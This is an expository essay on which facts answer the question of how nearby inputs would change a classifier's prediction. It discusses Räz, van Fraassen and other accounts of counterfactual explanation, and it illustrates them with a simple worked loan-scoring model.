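# Which facts answer the question of how nearby inputs would change a classifier's prediction

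## The question about nearby inputs and how it is narrowed down

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into a fixed set of classes, such as loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". Developers usually build one by machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit well with the known correct classes of past cases. People whose cases are classified may want to know why they got a particular output. One way to answer is to tell them how their case would have had to differ to get a different output. Philosophers of science and computer scientists have given different accounts of which facts such an answer may draw on.

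### A loan model with two inputs

Suppose a bank decides on loans from two numbers, an applicant's yearly income x1 and outstanding debt x2, both in thousands of dollars. Its program computes

score = x1 − 2·x2 − 20

and the bank approves the loan when the score is at least 0. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 40 − 30 − 20 = −10, so the bank refuses. With an income of 50 and the same debt the score would be exactly 0 and the bank would approve. It would also approve with the income unchanged and a debt of 10. Real lenders use more inputs and messier formulas, but two inputs are enough to fix the vocabulary.

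Every possible applicant is a point on a plane with income on one axis and debt on the other. This plane is the input space. The predictor, F, is the function from inputs to predictions. It assigns 1 (approve) to every point with a score of 0 or more and 0 (refuse) to the rest. The model, M, is the trained system that computes F, including its architecture (here, a weighted sum followed by a cut-off) and its parameters (here 1, −2 and −20). Different models can compute the same predictor. For example, a model that calculates 2·x1 − 4·x2 − 40 and approves at 0 or above has different parameters but makes the same prediction for every applicant.

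The decision boundary is the set of points where the output of F changes from one class to another, here the line x1 = 2·x2 + 20. A flip is an input whose prediction differs from that of the original input, so (50, 15) and (40, 10) are both flips for our applicant, and so is a millionaire without debts. Deciding which flips are close requires a distance, which is a rule that assigns a number to each pair of inputs. The simplest rule here adds up the changes in thousands of dollars, which puts (50, 15) at a distance of 10 from the applicant and (40, 10) at a distance of 5. Other rules would give other numbers. A ball is the set of all inputs within a given distance of the original. Under the adding-up rule, a change of one thousand dollars raises the score by at most 2 points, and the applicant is 10 points short, so any ball with a radius below 5 contains only refusals.

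### Adam, the apple and the contrast

Philosophers call what is to be explained the explanandum and what explains it the explanans. If a window shattered because someone threw a rock at it, the shattering is the explanandum and the throw is the explanans. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, a chapter for a volume on the philosophy of science of machine learning, Räz (2024) starts from the working definition that an explanation answers a question of the form "Why φ?". He then uses a standard example to show how much such a question leaves open.

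According to *Explanation's Many Contrasts*, to explain something is, very roughly, to show what singled out the actual fact from the alternatives the questioner has in mind. These alternatives, called the contrast, can differ even when the event is the same. Suppose someone asks, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If they stress "Adam", they want to know why he ate it rather than somebody else, and a good answer is that nobody else was there. If they stress "the apple", they want to know why he chose that food, so it makes sense to answer that there was also pie but Adam is watching his diet. His diet doesn't explain why no other person got to the apple first, so this answer wouldn't work for the first question.

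The outcome that failed to happen is easily confused with the changed condition under which it would have happened. Miller (2018) separates the two in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology. For the refused applicant, approval is the outcome that failed to happen, and so the contrast, while an income of 50 is a changed condition. Someone looking for flips takes the contrast as given and searches for changed conditions.

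Miller also holds that people only ever ask for contrastive explanations, even when they leave the contrast unstated. Räz disagrees. He argues that if a predictor is simple enough, describing F fully answers a plain "why this prediction?" without comparing the prediction to an alternative. The bank's formula is an example, since it fits on one line.

### From the whole history to the neighbourhood of one input

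Räz applies the lesson of the apple to predictions, in three questions that he numbers Q4, Q5 and Q6.

Q4 is the open question of why this person got this prediction. It has no explicit contrast, and in principle it concerns everything that led to the output. For the loan, that includes the past cases on which the bank's developers trained the model, the procedure that set the weight on debt at −2, and someone's decision to consider only income and debt. Nobody could take all of this in, and Räz later says that, for this reason, reciting the entire history would not be an explanation at all.

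Q5 adds a contrast: why did this person get prediction 0, as opposed to getting prediction 1 from F? The words "from F" hold the predictor fixed. If the bank's previous formula had counted debt once instead of twice, the applicant would have scored 40 − 15 − 20 = 5 under it and got the loan. That might well belong in an answer to Q4, but it is irrelevant to Q5 because it involves a different predictor. Räz reads Q5 as a question about the general properties of F that yield the predictions 0 and 1. On that reading, the relevant facts concern F as a whole, meaning its entire boundary, and not the model's history or alternative models.

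Most of that boundary doesn't matter to our applicant. An income of 200 with a debt of 90 also lies exactly on the line (200 − 180 − 20 = 0), but a person who earns 40 can't use this fact. Räz supposes that someone in this position wants to know which changes would flip the decision with the least effort, so he arrives at Q6: which inputs are close to the original one, by some measure of distance, and get prediction 1? The answer doesn't depend on how F behaves far from the applicant. The general version of Q6 is the flip question: which inputs close to a given input get a different prediction from the same predictor?

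In the loan model, the last step barely reduces what one has to know. The boundary is a straight line, so anyone who knows that and knows a short stretch of it can draw the rest. The reduction is greater when the boundary bends. A neural network with hundreds of inputs can have a boundary that no one could describe in full, while a description of the boundary near one applicant may still be short. Räz points out later in the chapter that answering the narrow question requires in principle no information beyond F, because complete knowledge of F would entail the answer to every question about particular changes. People need the narrow question when they cannot obtain F as a whole, or could not survey it if they did.

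Räz acknowledges a drawback of this narrowing. Someone who asks Q6 has already accepted the predictor, which may itself deserve a challenge. Perhaps the applicant should ask why the bank counts debt twice and whether it should use a different model, instead of how to find ten thousand dollars.

### Why a "which" question can ask for an explanation

Under Räz's working definition, an explanation answers a why-question, but Q6 begins with "which". He still counts Q6 as a possible request for an explanation because it asks for information about properties that matter to the classification, in particular the ball around the original input in which every point gets the same prediction. In the loan example, the applicant learns from an answer to Q6 that a debt lower by 5 would have been enough and that, under the adding-up rule, no smaller change would have been. An answer to Q5 would have included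 this information.

Räz supports the point with a parallel case, Q7: which input yielded the prediction for this person? Q7 is neither a why-question nor contrastive, and its whole answer is "(40, 15)". But the input partly determines the output, so naming it partially explains the output. Suppose the applicant owes only 5 but a clerk typed 15. Learning the input would then explain the refusal, since the correct figures would have scored 10. Räz admits that accepting Q7 means departing from his definition, which he had offered as a first approximation.

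Miller, too, defines explanations as answers to why-questions and then allows that they can also answer what-questions and how-questions. He counts "what if" questions as how-questions. The philosopher Charles Cross went further in 1991 with a theory of explanatory how-questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on questions. Cross counts a how-question as explanatory if "how" can be paraphrased as "in what way". "How do DNA molecules replicate?" meets this test, but "How far is it to Cleveland?" does not, because its answer is only a distance.

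The second example raises a doubt about Q6, which also mentions distance and could be read as a request for a list of points on a map. But Q6 passes Cross's test when reworded as "In what way would the applicant's figures have to differ for F to approve?" Comparing a list of approved applicants with the applicant's own figures and the refusal shows what the refusal depended on, though the list alone would explain nothing. Räz claims only that Q6 "can be interpreted as explanatory", and the argument seems to support that much.

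### Where the question came from

Räz traces the discussion of such answers in machine learning to *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017). They began by asking what people could expect to be told about automated decisions under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. They wanted explanations that would help a person understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without having to follow the program's internal logic. Their main example is a person whom a lender turned down on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted on £45,000.

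A counterfactual explanation states how an input would have to differ for the prediction to differ. Wachter and colleagues define it as a statement that a score was returned because certain variables had certain values, and that a different score would have been returned if those variables had had certain other values and everything else had stayed constant. Such a statement describes how the decision depends on facts about the person, without describing the program's internal state. They left out the internal state for practical reasons. A network they trained for one demonstration had 941 weights with only three inputs, and they saw little hope of conveying the internal state of such systems to a layperson.

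Ideally, they add, the altered values should differ from the real ones as little as possible. To find them, they hold the trained model fixed and search for an input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered input, f(x′) is the model's numerical output for x′, y′ is the desired output, and d is the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving away from the original input. The number λ sets their relative weight. Because the formula takes the maximum over λ, the penalty for any miss, however small, can grow without limit. The solution is therefore the input closest to x whose output is exactly y′.

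In the loan model, suppose f is the score, y′ is 0, and distance is the sum of the changes, as before. With λ at 0.01, the total to be minimised is 0.01 × 100 = 1 at (40, 15) and 5 at (40, 10), so the search stays at (40, 15). With λ at 1, the total at (40, 15) is 100, and the lowest total is at a debt of about 10.1, where the score is −0.25, just short of approval. Larger values of λ bring the debt closer to 10. Wachter and colleagues raise λ step by step and stop when the solution is close enough to the target.

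Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the search was not new. David Martens and Foster Provost had already looked for words whose removal from a web page would stop a classifier from labelling it "adult". Researchers on adversarial perturbations, who try to fool image classifiers with changes that people can hardly see, had been solving almost the same problem. One of their methods, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class. Wachter and colleagues added the proposal to give the result to the person concerned as an explanation. Their formula returns a single closest input, whereas the flip question concerns all the close ones. However, they recommend giving people several different counterfactuals where a single one would not help.

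### Four views of what belongs in an answer

The dispute is over which facts are relevant to the flip question, given that "close" may have no exact definition. Räz holds that the question itself limits the relevant facts, so an answer has to draw on the decision boundary and possibly on further properties of F. A second view, which goes back to Bas van Fraassen's theory of why-questions, is that the context in which someone asks also determines what kind of fact can be an answer. A third view is that a report of where the boundary runs needs an explanation of its own, which has to come from the structure of M. The fourth view adds facts about the data and the world, such as whether the applicant could really pay off a third of the debt, or whether anyone with the altered figures exists.

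## The view that the question itself limits the relevant facts

Everyone in this dispute accepts that explanation depends on context to some extent. For example, context shows whether someone who asks about Adam and the apple is interested in Adam or in the apple. The dispute is over whether context can also determine what kind of fact may answer the question once the question is clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* distinguishes these two roles of context. Any theory of explanation can allow that one audience wants to know about the photoelectric effect and another about the bending of starlight by the sun. But traditional theories would face a problem if people's interests also determined whether a given set of facts explains a fully specified explanandum.

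Räz calls the idea that context has this second role radical context dependence, and he rejects it. He accepts milder forms, in which the right explanation can depend on the type of model, the field where it is used, the audience and the audience's purpose. Stating a contrast is one way to make such interests explicit. But he argues that if the person asking could decide whether an answer is adequate, adequacy might depend on their mood, and calling something an explanation would mean very little. This argument takes up only a few sentences of his chapter. He posted the chapter as a preprint in March 2024, and it has since been published in *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning* (Durán and Pozzi, 2026).

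### The argument in steps

With its unstated assumptions filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone who asks the flip question about an input x wants to know which inputs close to x get a different prediction from F.
2. A fact is relevant to this question only if it helps to settle which inputs those are.
3. On any reasonable reading of "close", what settles this is where F's decision boundary runs near x, possibly together with further facts about F.
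4. So an adequate answer has to draw on these facts, and facts of other kinds are irrelevant, whoever is asking and for whatever purpose.
5. According to radical context dependence, context can freely determine which kind of fact counts as an answer.
6. So radical context dependence is false of the flip question, and the adequacy of an explanation is not wholly a matter of context.

Räz comes close to stating premise 3 as worded here when he remarks that the notion of distance need not be completely rigorous. He leaves unstated premise 2, which is the target of the main objection to the argument.

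Step 4 combines two claims, that an adequate answer must draw on the boundary and that nothing outside F is relevant. The first is enough to reach the conclusion, because context can't replace facts that every adequate answer must include. The second is stronger, since a person could accept the first and still want to add, say, whether the applicant is able to pay off any debt.

One counterexample refutes the claim that context always decides what kind of fact can answer a question, but it doesn't show that every question limits its answers as firmly as the question about nearby inputs does.

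### Why only the predictor inside the ball matters

For any exact distance, there is a short proof of the central point in premise 3. Suppose x gets prediction 0, and choose a distance d and a radius r. The answer to the flip question is then the set

A(F) = { z : d(x, z) ≤ r and F(z) = 1 }

which contains every input z that lies in the ball and gets prediction 1. Now take a second predictor, G, that makes the same predictions as F inside the ball and any predictions whatever outside it. If z belongs to A(F), then z lies in the ball and F(z) = 1. Since G agrees with F there, G(z) = 1 as well, so z belongs to A(G). The same reasoning with F and G swapped shows that every member of A(G) belongs to A(F). The two predictors therefore have exactly the same answer.

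With only two classes, anyone who has the whole set A(F) can also work out what F predicts everywhere in the ball, because every input in the ball that is missing from A(F) gets prediction 0.

In the loan model, suppose an applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 15. Under the adding-up rule, the ball of radius 6 around (40, 15) is a diamond. The boundary cuts off a small triangle with corners at (42, 11), (40, 9) and roughly (39.3, 9.7), and this triangle is the complete answer. If the bank starts refusing everyone with an income above 200, F changes for many inputs, but all of them are more than 160 away from the applicant. The new rule therefore doesn't change the triangle, or the answer for any other radius up to 160. At a radius of 170 it would change the answer, because (205, 15), at a distance of 165, used to be a flip and no longer is.

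The proof works for every choice of d and r. If "close" is vague, it may be unclear which ball the applicant means, and different distances can put different inputs into the answer. But however "close" is made exact, the facts that determine which inputs are in the answer are facts about F inside some ball.

Veglianti, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) narrow the region further in *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off*. They define an input's margin as its distance from the nearest point of the decision boundary. No flip is closer than the margin, because the straight path from the input to a flip has to cross the boundary. All flips within a radius r therefore lie in the shell between the margin and r, and if r is smaller than the margin there are none. The applicant's margin under the adding-up rule is 5, so with a radius of 6 one only needs to search the inputs between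 5 and 6 away.

If the boundary is straight and d is ordinary straight-line distance, the inputs that flip the prediction fill a cap of the ball with a half-angle of arccos(margin/r). The applicant's straight-line margin is about 4.5, so the angle is about 42 degrees at a radius of 6. The distance and direction of the nearest boundary point are then enough to work out the answer for every radius. Veglianti and colleagues treat whether the altered inputs are realistic as a separate question from whether the prediction changes, and set it aside.

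A predictor's accuracy doesn't determine which nearby inputs would change its prediction. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, studied systems with a pretrained encoder, which turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, and a classifier head, which draws a boundary among those lists. When they kept the encoder and varied only the head, the results of their search for nearby counterfactuals changed while predictive performance stayed largely the same. Two banks could therefore make equally good decisions overall but have to give the same applicant different answers about which changes would have reversed a rejection.

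### What further information about the predictor adds

Räz doesn't say what the "further information" about F might be. It could include which class is on each side of the boundary, since a line on a map of incomes and debts doesn't show which side the bank approves. With two classes, the applicant's own refusal shows which side is which. One also has to know how the bank treats points on the line itself, since (40, 10) is a flip only because the bank approves at a score of exactly 0. If the bank required a score above 0, the applicant would have to get the debt slightly below 10.

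With more than two classes, it also matters which class lies beyond the boundary. Suppose the bank sends applicants with scores from 0 up to 5 to a loan officer and approves only those with 5 or more. A debt of 10 would then send our applicant to a loan officer, and approval would take a debt of 7.5. A list of the close inputs that get *any* different prediction can be complete without including the class each one gets, so it may not show which ones get approval.

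The score is a more doubtful candidate. F only assigns classes, and the model with doubled parameters computes the same F but gives this applicant −20 instead of −10. The score is therefore a fact about M rather than F, unless the bank issues it as part of its prediction. The score is also of little use to applicants who don't know how much a thousand dollars would change it.

The slope of the boundary, however, is a fact about F, and it is the same for both models, with a thousand dollars less debt making up for two thousand dollars less income. The complete set of flips already determines this slope, which is the slope of one side of the triangle, but the slope is much easier to remember and use than a set of points. Similarly, the boundary's shape matters because where the boundary bends, the applicant can't rely on the same trade-off for long.

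So the predictions inside the ball determine the answer, while facts such as the slope make it easier to use. This difference matters when people receive only part of the answer, such as a single flip, and have to guess the rest. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) tests such guesses by using a very simple classifier in place of the user. This classifier has only the original input and a handful of counterfactuals, and it gives each new input the class of the nearest one. The test compares the classes it assigns with the real model's predictions at 1,000 random points on each of several spheres around the original input.

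If this stand-in were given only the refusal at (40, 15) and the flip at (40, 10), it would put the limit for debt halfway between them, at 12.5. It would then wrongly predict that the bank would approve an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 12. A person could avoid this mistake by learning that (40, 10) is the *closest* flip, although this adds no new flip to the list.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give a mathematical account of how much one can learn from an explanation. They consider functions that, like the bank's score, give a number for each input. Someone who knows only what general kind of function the bank uses starts with all functions of that kind and keeps those that give the same output for the applicant as the bank's function. This person then keeps only those that would also have led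 to the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step makes the set less complex. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random noise.

By this standard, counterfactual explanations are not informative if the function could be any differentiable one, meaning any function with a slope everywhere. They become informative for Lipschitz-continuous functions, which have a limit on how fast the output can change with distance. In the loan model, for example, an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 5 has a score of 10. Since the score changes by at most 2 points per thousand dollars, everyone within a distance of 5 is approved too. Without such a limit, a smooth function could approve a debt of 5 and refuse a debt of 4.9. The flip at (40, 5) is correct with or without the limit, but only the limit allows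 conclusions about its neighbours. This seems to be the strongest argument for including further information about the predictor. Günther and colleagues also suggest explanations that cover a whole region around the input, and a full answer to the flip question does so.

Some facts that one can compute from F don't help, though. Feature attribution methods give each input feature a share of the credit for an output. Two of the most common, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are "complete", which means that the shares add up to the difference between this output and the output for a baseline, such as a typical applicant. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), completeness is a problem when one wants to infer how a model would behave if the input changed. For moderately rich classes of models, one can't conclude without strong further assumptions that complete methods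 do better than random guessing.

If a bank's predictor uses only income, the attribution has to assign income the whole difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's, whatever the predictor does with slightly higher incomes. Two predictors can therefore have the same attribution even if different nearby changes would flip their predictions. The attribution correctly describes the predictor's outputs, but it doesn't answer which nearby changes would flip the prediction. "Further information about the predictor" therefore has to mean information that bears on how it behaves within the ball of nearby inputs.

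How much of this a person should receive depends on who they are, and Räz accepts this form of context dependence. An expert and a layperson may ask the same question and need different answers. One could give the layperson a sketch of the full explanation, but a sketch can mislead without a warning about what it omits, and a thorough warning can overwhelm people. He considers adding expert guidance fitted to the layperson's goals, which would cost more. For the flip question, the layperson would still receive a sketch of F's behaviour near the applicant.

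### From the neighbourhood to the whole predictor

Räz concludes that a global explanation, one that covers F as a whole, would make single counterfactuals unnecessary, because complete knowledge of F entails every nearby flip. But the nearby flips don't usually entail the rest of F. When the bank began to refuse incomes above 200, no predictions changed near our applicant, so nobody could have discovered the new rule by examining only nearby inputs.

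Linear models are the exception. Räz (2024) points out in *ML interpretability* that they are the only models in which the same change in an input has the same effect on the output everywhere.

A counterfactual can be useful even when it adds no information. In the same article, Räz says that we understand a predictor to the extent that we grasp it, for example by observing how changes to the input affect the output or by picturing the function's shape. Grasping becomes harder as the number of inputs grows, even for linear models. If a lender published a linear formula with 300 inputs, the formula would entail every change that flips a decision, but applicants would still have to work out which change was easiest for them.

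Räz doubts that there is a formal test for when a predictor is simple enough for people to grasp as a whole. Linear models and small decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no splits, are both easy to understand, but for different reasons.

### Questions without a contrast and questions about the predictor

Q7, the question of which input led to the prediction, is evidence that the contrast between two predictions is not the only thing that limits the answer to the flip question. Q7 has no contrast, yet only one fact can answer it.

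Defenders of the view that all explanations are contrastive can answer some alleged counterexamples by supplying a contrast. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* notes that even a plain "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can be rephrased with one, such as "rather than not eat it". This reply works for the open why-question Q4 but is harder to apply to Q7, a "which" question. The argument about the flip question doesn't depend on whether all explanations are contrastive, because that question has a contrast either way.

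A more serious limitation is that the flip question takes the predictor for granted, unlike Q8, which is the question of which predictor function or model produced the prediction. Once applicants know the answer to Q8, they can ask why the bank doesn't use a different model.

Räz takes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin the example of a black-box model that predicts no better than one people can understand. He thinks this alone may be sufficient grounds to challenge the black-box model's decisions. He mentions recent results which suggest that the two kinds of model perform similarly, at least on tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as a lender's records). If we accept those results, he writes, we should prefer the models people can understand. In principle, one can ask for an explanation of any part of the process, including why anyone makes such decisions at all.

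The argument therefore shows which facts are relevant once someone asks how nearby inputs would change the prediction, but it gives no reason to ask that question. A bank could answer every complaint with an accurate list of changes that would have reversed its decision, without ever having to defend its formula.

Earlier in the chapter, Räz argues that people who want to understand only F may still benefit from an explanation that draws on M and on the training procedure, and he calls it a misconception that a model's inner workings are irrelevant to them. This seems to conflict with the exclusion in step 4, but one can reconcile the two passages by separating two requests. If someone wants a list of close flips, knowledge of M is only a means of finding out what F does, but facts about M may be part of the answer if they want to know why F has a boundary there.

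### Does a correct answer also explain?

The main objection to the argument is that premise 2 concerns only what makes an answer correct, which every which-question limits. The question of which villages lie within ten kilometres of Bern, for example, severely limits the relevant facts, and no change of context could make the mayor's age one of them. But a list of villages doesn't explain anything. Defenders of radical context dependence can therefore accept premise 2, because their claim is about what makes an answer *explanatory*. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon's complaint against van Fraassen, that his theory lets almost any truth explain any other, was also about explanation, not correctness.

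One reply is that an explanation has to supply what the person requested. If the applicant asks which nearby inputs would change the prediction and the bank responds with the history of its founding, the response fails as an explanation because it doesn't answer the question. Räz concludes only that adequacy is not *completely* context dependent, so he needs only one condition that holds in every context. But this establishes little, since few people would deny that an answer has to address the question.

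A better reply is that flips, unlike villages, show what an outcome depended on when someone compares them with the refused input. Many philosophers hold that explaining an outcome means showing how it would have differed under different conditions. On that view, the facts that make an answer to the flip question correct also make it explanatory. This fits Räz's general requirement that people can grasp an explanation and that it has a basis in fact. The boundary is in the same place for every audience, even though audiences differ in what they can grasp.

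This reply seems to succeed for the flip question, but it relies on a view of explanation that doesn't follow from the question alone. If the applicant instead asks, "Why did I get a refusal rather than an approval from F?", the training procedure seems like a possible part of the answer, because it gave debt the weight of −2 that led to the refusal. Räz would exclude it, since he reads such a question as being about the properties of F. His opponents can respond that context is what favours this reading. They can't say the same about "Which close inputs would get approval?", because no fact about training could appear on a list of inputs. The argument is therefore stronger for questions that look less like requests for an explanation.

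Not everyone would agree that the why-question is looser. In *Scientific explanation and disciplinary goals*, Wayne describes a traditional view, which he rejects, that there is only one correct explanation once the explanandum and the contrast are fully specified. Räz needs only a weaker claim. He hopes that each reasonable kind of request will turn out to have a limited set of acceptable answers, but admits that nobody has identified these sets yet.

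## The view that context also decides what is relevant

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen gives context a much larger role in explanation than Räz does. He calls explanation "a three-term relation between theory, fact, and context" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and he thought philosophers had gone wrong by treating it as a relation between only a theory and a fact. An explanation answers a question, and people use the same words to ask for different things in different contexts.

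### A why-question in three parts

According to van Fraassen, a why-question consists of a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation, and context supplies all three. The topic is the fact to be explained, and the contrast class is the set of alternatives to it. A fact counts as an answer only if it bears the relevance relation to the topic and the contrast class.

Van Fraassen's example is the question of why an electrical conductor is warped. Context shows whether the conductor is being compared with a straight one or with itself at an earlier time. It also shows what kind of answer the person wants. Someone investigating a fault wants to know what bent the conductor, while someone learning how a power station works may want to know what the shape is for.

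For the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, the topic is the refusal. The contrast may be approval, or a neighbour whose application succeeded. The relevance relation is harder to tell from the wording of the question. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, quote a list of things people can request by asking "why", including causal factors, a justification and a purpose. If the applicant wants the cause, the bank can answer that the two figures gave a score of −10. It might justify the refusal by saying that many past borrowers with similar figures failed to repay, or say that its purpose was to limit losses. All of these answers can be true, but an applicant who wanted one could fairly complain about getting another.

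Van Fraassen adds rules for evaluating answers. The answer and the topic must be true, and the other members of the contrast class must be false. The answer must also favour the topic, that is, raise its probability relative to the alternatives, and it must compare well with other answers to the same question. The theory is attractive mainly because it explains why no single relation between theory and fact, such as logical deduction, has fitted all the cases that people accept as explanations.

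### The objection that anything could explain anything

Normally, a tower's height explains the length of its shadow. In a story from van Fraassen's chapter on explanation, someone built a tower to a certain height so that its shadow would have a certain length, and the shadow's length seems to explain the height. This suggests that the direction of explanation depends on what people are interested in.

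Kitcher and Salmon replied in 1987 that the builder's *desire* for such a shadow explains the height, and that the shadow itself doesn't explain it in either context. The same reply works for the loan model. The boundary explains why the bank would approve an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10. If the bank chose its formula so that people with these figures would get a loan, the bank's intention, not the approval itself, explains the boundary.

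Kitcher and Salmon also had a more general objection, which one can set out in four steps:

1. Van Fraassen places hardly any restrictions on what can be a relevance relation.
2. For any two truths P and A, one can therefore find a relevance relation that A bears to P and its contrast class.
3. If context selects this relation, A is relevant to P.
4. So any truth can explain any other.

Their example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports it, is a relation of "astral influence". If this is the relevance relation, the positions of heavenly bodies at the time of someone's death explain why the person died then. The position of Saturn could likewise explain why the bank refused our applicant.

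Van Fraassen's rules for evaluating answers don't clearly prevent this. Suppose that, by coincidence, the bank refused unusually many people while Saturn was in that position. Then Saturn's position raises the probability of a refusal. It makes no difference once we know the applicant's income and debt, but the rules compare an answer only with other answers to the *same* question. The relevance relation is part of the question, so an answer about income and debt belongs to a different question from one about astral influence.

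A defender of van Fraassen can say that background knowledge also belongs to the context. Modern science doesn't recognise astral influence, so it can't serve as a relevance relation in a scientific explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers this plausible but objects that it makes a scientific explanation little more than one that uses claims and relevance relations scientists currently accept. That gives no guidance when scientists agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something. In the dispute about classifiers, for example, everyone can agree on where the boundary runs and still disagree about whether it explains a refusal. Van Fraassen's defenders can answer that no stricter theory has worked.

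### Where the flip question falls

The objection concerns interests that affect whether one fact explains another, not those that only determine what someone wants explained. In the flip question, the applicant's interests determine which original input and predictor the question is about, the contrast with approval, and some idea of what is close. A bank manager who asks the same question to find out how applicants might game the formula should get the same answer.

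The question of which close inputs would change a prediction already contains what van Fraassen calls its relevance relation. Someone who asks which close inputs would get approval has said what kind of fact would be an answer, so only the meaning of "close" depends on context. Van Fraassen's theory can accommodate this question because it allows people to state the relevance relation openly.

How far Räz and van Fraassen disagree therefore depends on what counts as part of the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is natural to read van Fraassen as claiming that even when the explanandum is fully specified, interests still decide what explains it. On this reading, the explanandum consists of the topic and the contrast, but not the relevance relation. If the relevance relation is part of the question, however, then once someone has fixed all three parts, it is a fact whether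 an answer bears that relation to the topic and contrast. Context can still affect how good the answer is, but not whether it bears that relation.

### Asking users what kind of explanation they want

Naik and Turán propose a design method based on the open relevance relation. Developers would first ask users to specify the kind of explanation they need, and then either build a program that produces it or show that this is impossible. Developers usually choose a familiar form of explanation, such as a decision tree, and give it to everyone.

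Naik and Turán use Giovanni Boniolo's formal version of van Fraassen's theory. It adds a knowledge base, a person whose background knowledge is part of that base, and a context within the background knowledge that contains the relevance relation R. The statement "because A" answers the question "why P rather than the other members of X?" if R holds between A and the pair ⟨P, X⟩, A is valid and plausible in the context, and P is more valid and plausible there than the other members of X. Naik and Turán stress that R can be any form of reasoning the user employs and that the account involves no notion of truth.

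One of their examples comes from chemistry, where networks classify molecules represented as graphs of atoms and bonds. Chemists often want to know which part of a molecule mattered. The program GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the graph, along with some features of its atoms, that carries a lot of information about the network's output. Here the relevance relation is being a part of the molecule, so a list of similar molecules with different classifications would not answer the chemist's question.

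This is good evidence that users in different fields want different kinds of explanation, but weaker evidence that context decides what counts as an explanation. The chemist chooses the form of the answer, but which part of the molecule carries information about the output depends on the network. Naik and Turán note the objection that van Fraassen doesn't say what may be a relevance relation, and respond by leaving the choice to the user. Their definition alone would therefore not rule out horoscopes if a user wanted them.

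### Understanding as the aim

Some philosophers who emphasise context share Kitcher and Salmon's worry. Andrés Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), writes that van Fraassen's theory lacks any sort of objectivity. He proposes aiming for understanding instead of explanation. A traditional explanation has to be true, and he thinks this condition is impossible to meet for individual decisions by opaque models. Understanding does not require complete accuracy. A subway map, for example, helps people understand the network although it distorts the distances. A doctor who uses a model also needs a different representation of it than the engineer who built it.

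In *Axe the X in XAI*, a chapter in the same volume as Räz's, Páez holds that people have such understanding of a system if they can use what they know about it, for instance to work out what would happen if things were different. He recommends surrogate models, simple models that approximate an opaque one, and holds that context determines how much causal detail these models need. He is sceptical of single counterfactuals because people can learn from them how to change an output but not why it changes. In the earlier paper he even denies that an answer to "What changes would have brought about the other outcome?" is an explanation, since it is only a hypothetical statement.

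The loan model illustrates his worry. An applicant who learns only that a debt of 10 would have been low enough may wrongly conclude that the bank never accepts a debt above 10. A person with an income of 60 and a debt of 15 scores 60 − 30 − 20 = 10 and gets the loan.

Páez also cites a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues that tested whether people could identify the factor that decided a system's advice and whether they could predict its advice in new situations. Counterfactuals improved neither ability compared with no explanation. Rules helped people identify the decisive factor but didn't help them predict the advice. The result counts against relying on counterfactuals alone, but it only partly supports Páez's alternative, because the rules didn't improve prediction in new situations, which is close to what he means by understanding.

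His view is also less of a threat to Räz's than it first appears. The rule of thumb that the bank accepts a debt of up to a quarter of one's income is exactly right for people who earn 40, whose limit is 10. For people who earn 60, it gives a limit of 15 when the real one is 20. How much error is tolerable depends on context, that is, on who uses the rule and why, but the size of the error depends on F. If understanding means success in use, and the use is to anticipate predictions, then we can check whether someone has succeeded only against the predictor.

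### An account in which context selects among causes

In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) try to say systematically how the quality of an explanation depends on context. They avoid the problem of astral influence by fixing the kind of fact in advance, so that "because" always reports a cause, whoever is asking. Context affects the quality of an explanation through what the listener already knows and has to decide.

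The account has three stages. A literal listener hears "because A", rules out every possible situation in which A isn't a cause, and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. A speaker who can predict this chooses the statement that will lead the listener to the best actions, minus the cost of producing and processing it. Finally, a pragmatic listener draws further conclusions from the fact that the speaker chose this statement and not another. Harding and colleagues then measure how good an explanation is:

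goodness = expected reward after hearing the explanation − expected reward without it

In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who also has a thatched roof, asks why. He thinks it equally likely that such fires depend on the roof alone, on drought alone, on both together, or on either one. The roof matters in three of these four cases, so he starts with a probability of 3/4 that thatch is dangerous. If he hears "because of the thatched roof" and takes it literally, he can rule out the drought-only case, and the probability rises to 1. If he hears "because of the drought", he can rule out the roof-only case, and the probability falls to 2/3. Both statements may be true, but the one about the roof is more useful to Bob because he is deciding whether to replace his roof.

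The same measure applies to flips. Suppose our applicant can either earn 6 more or pay off 6 of the debt, but doesn't know how the bank weighs the two. More income would give a score of −4 and less debt a score of 2. If approval is worth 1 and the applicant has to guess, the expected reward is 1/2. After hearing that a debt of 10 would have been enough, the applicant pays off the debt and gets the loan, so the explanation has a goodness of 1/2. For someone who can't pay off anything, the same true statement has a goodness of 0.

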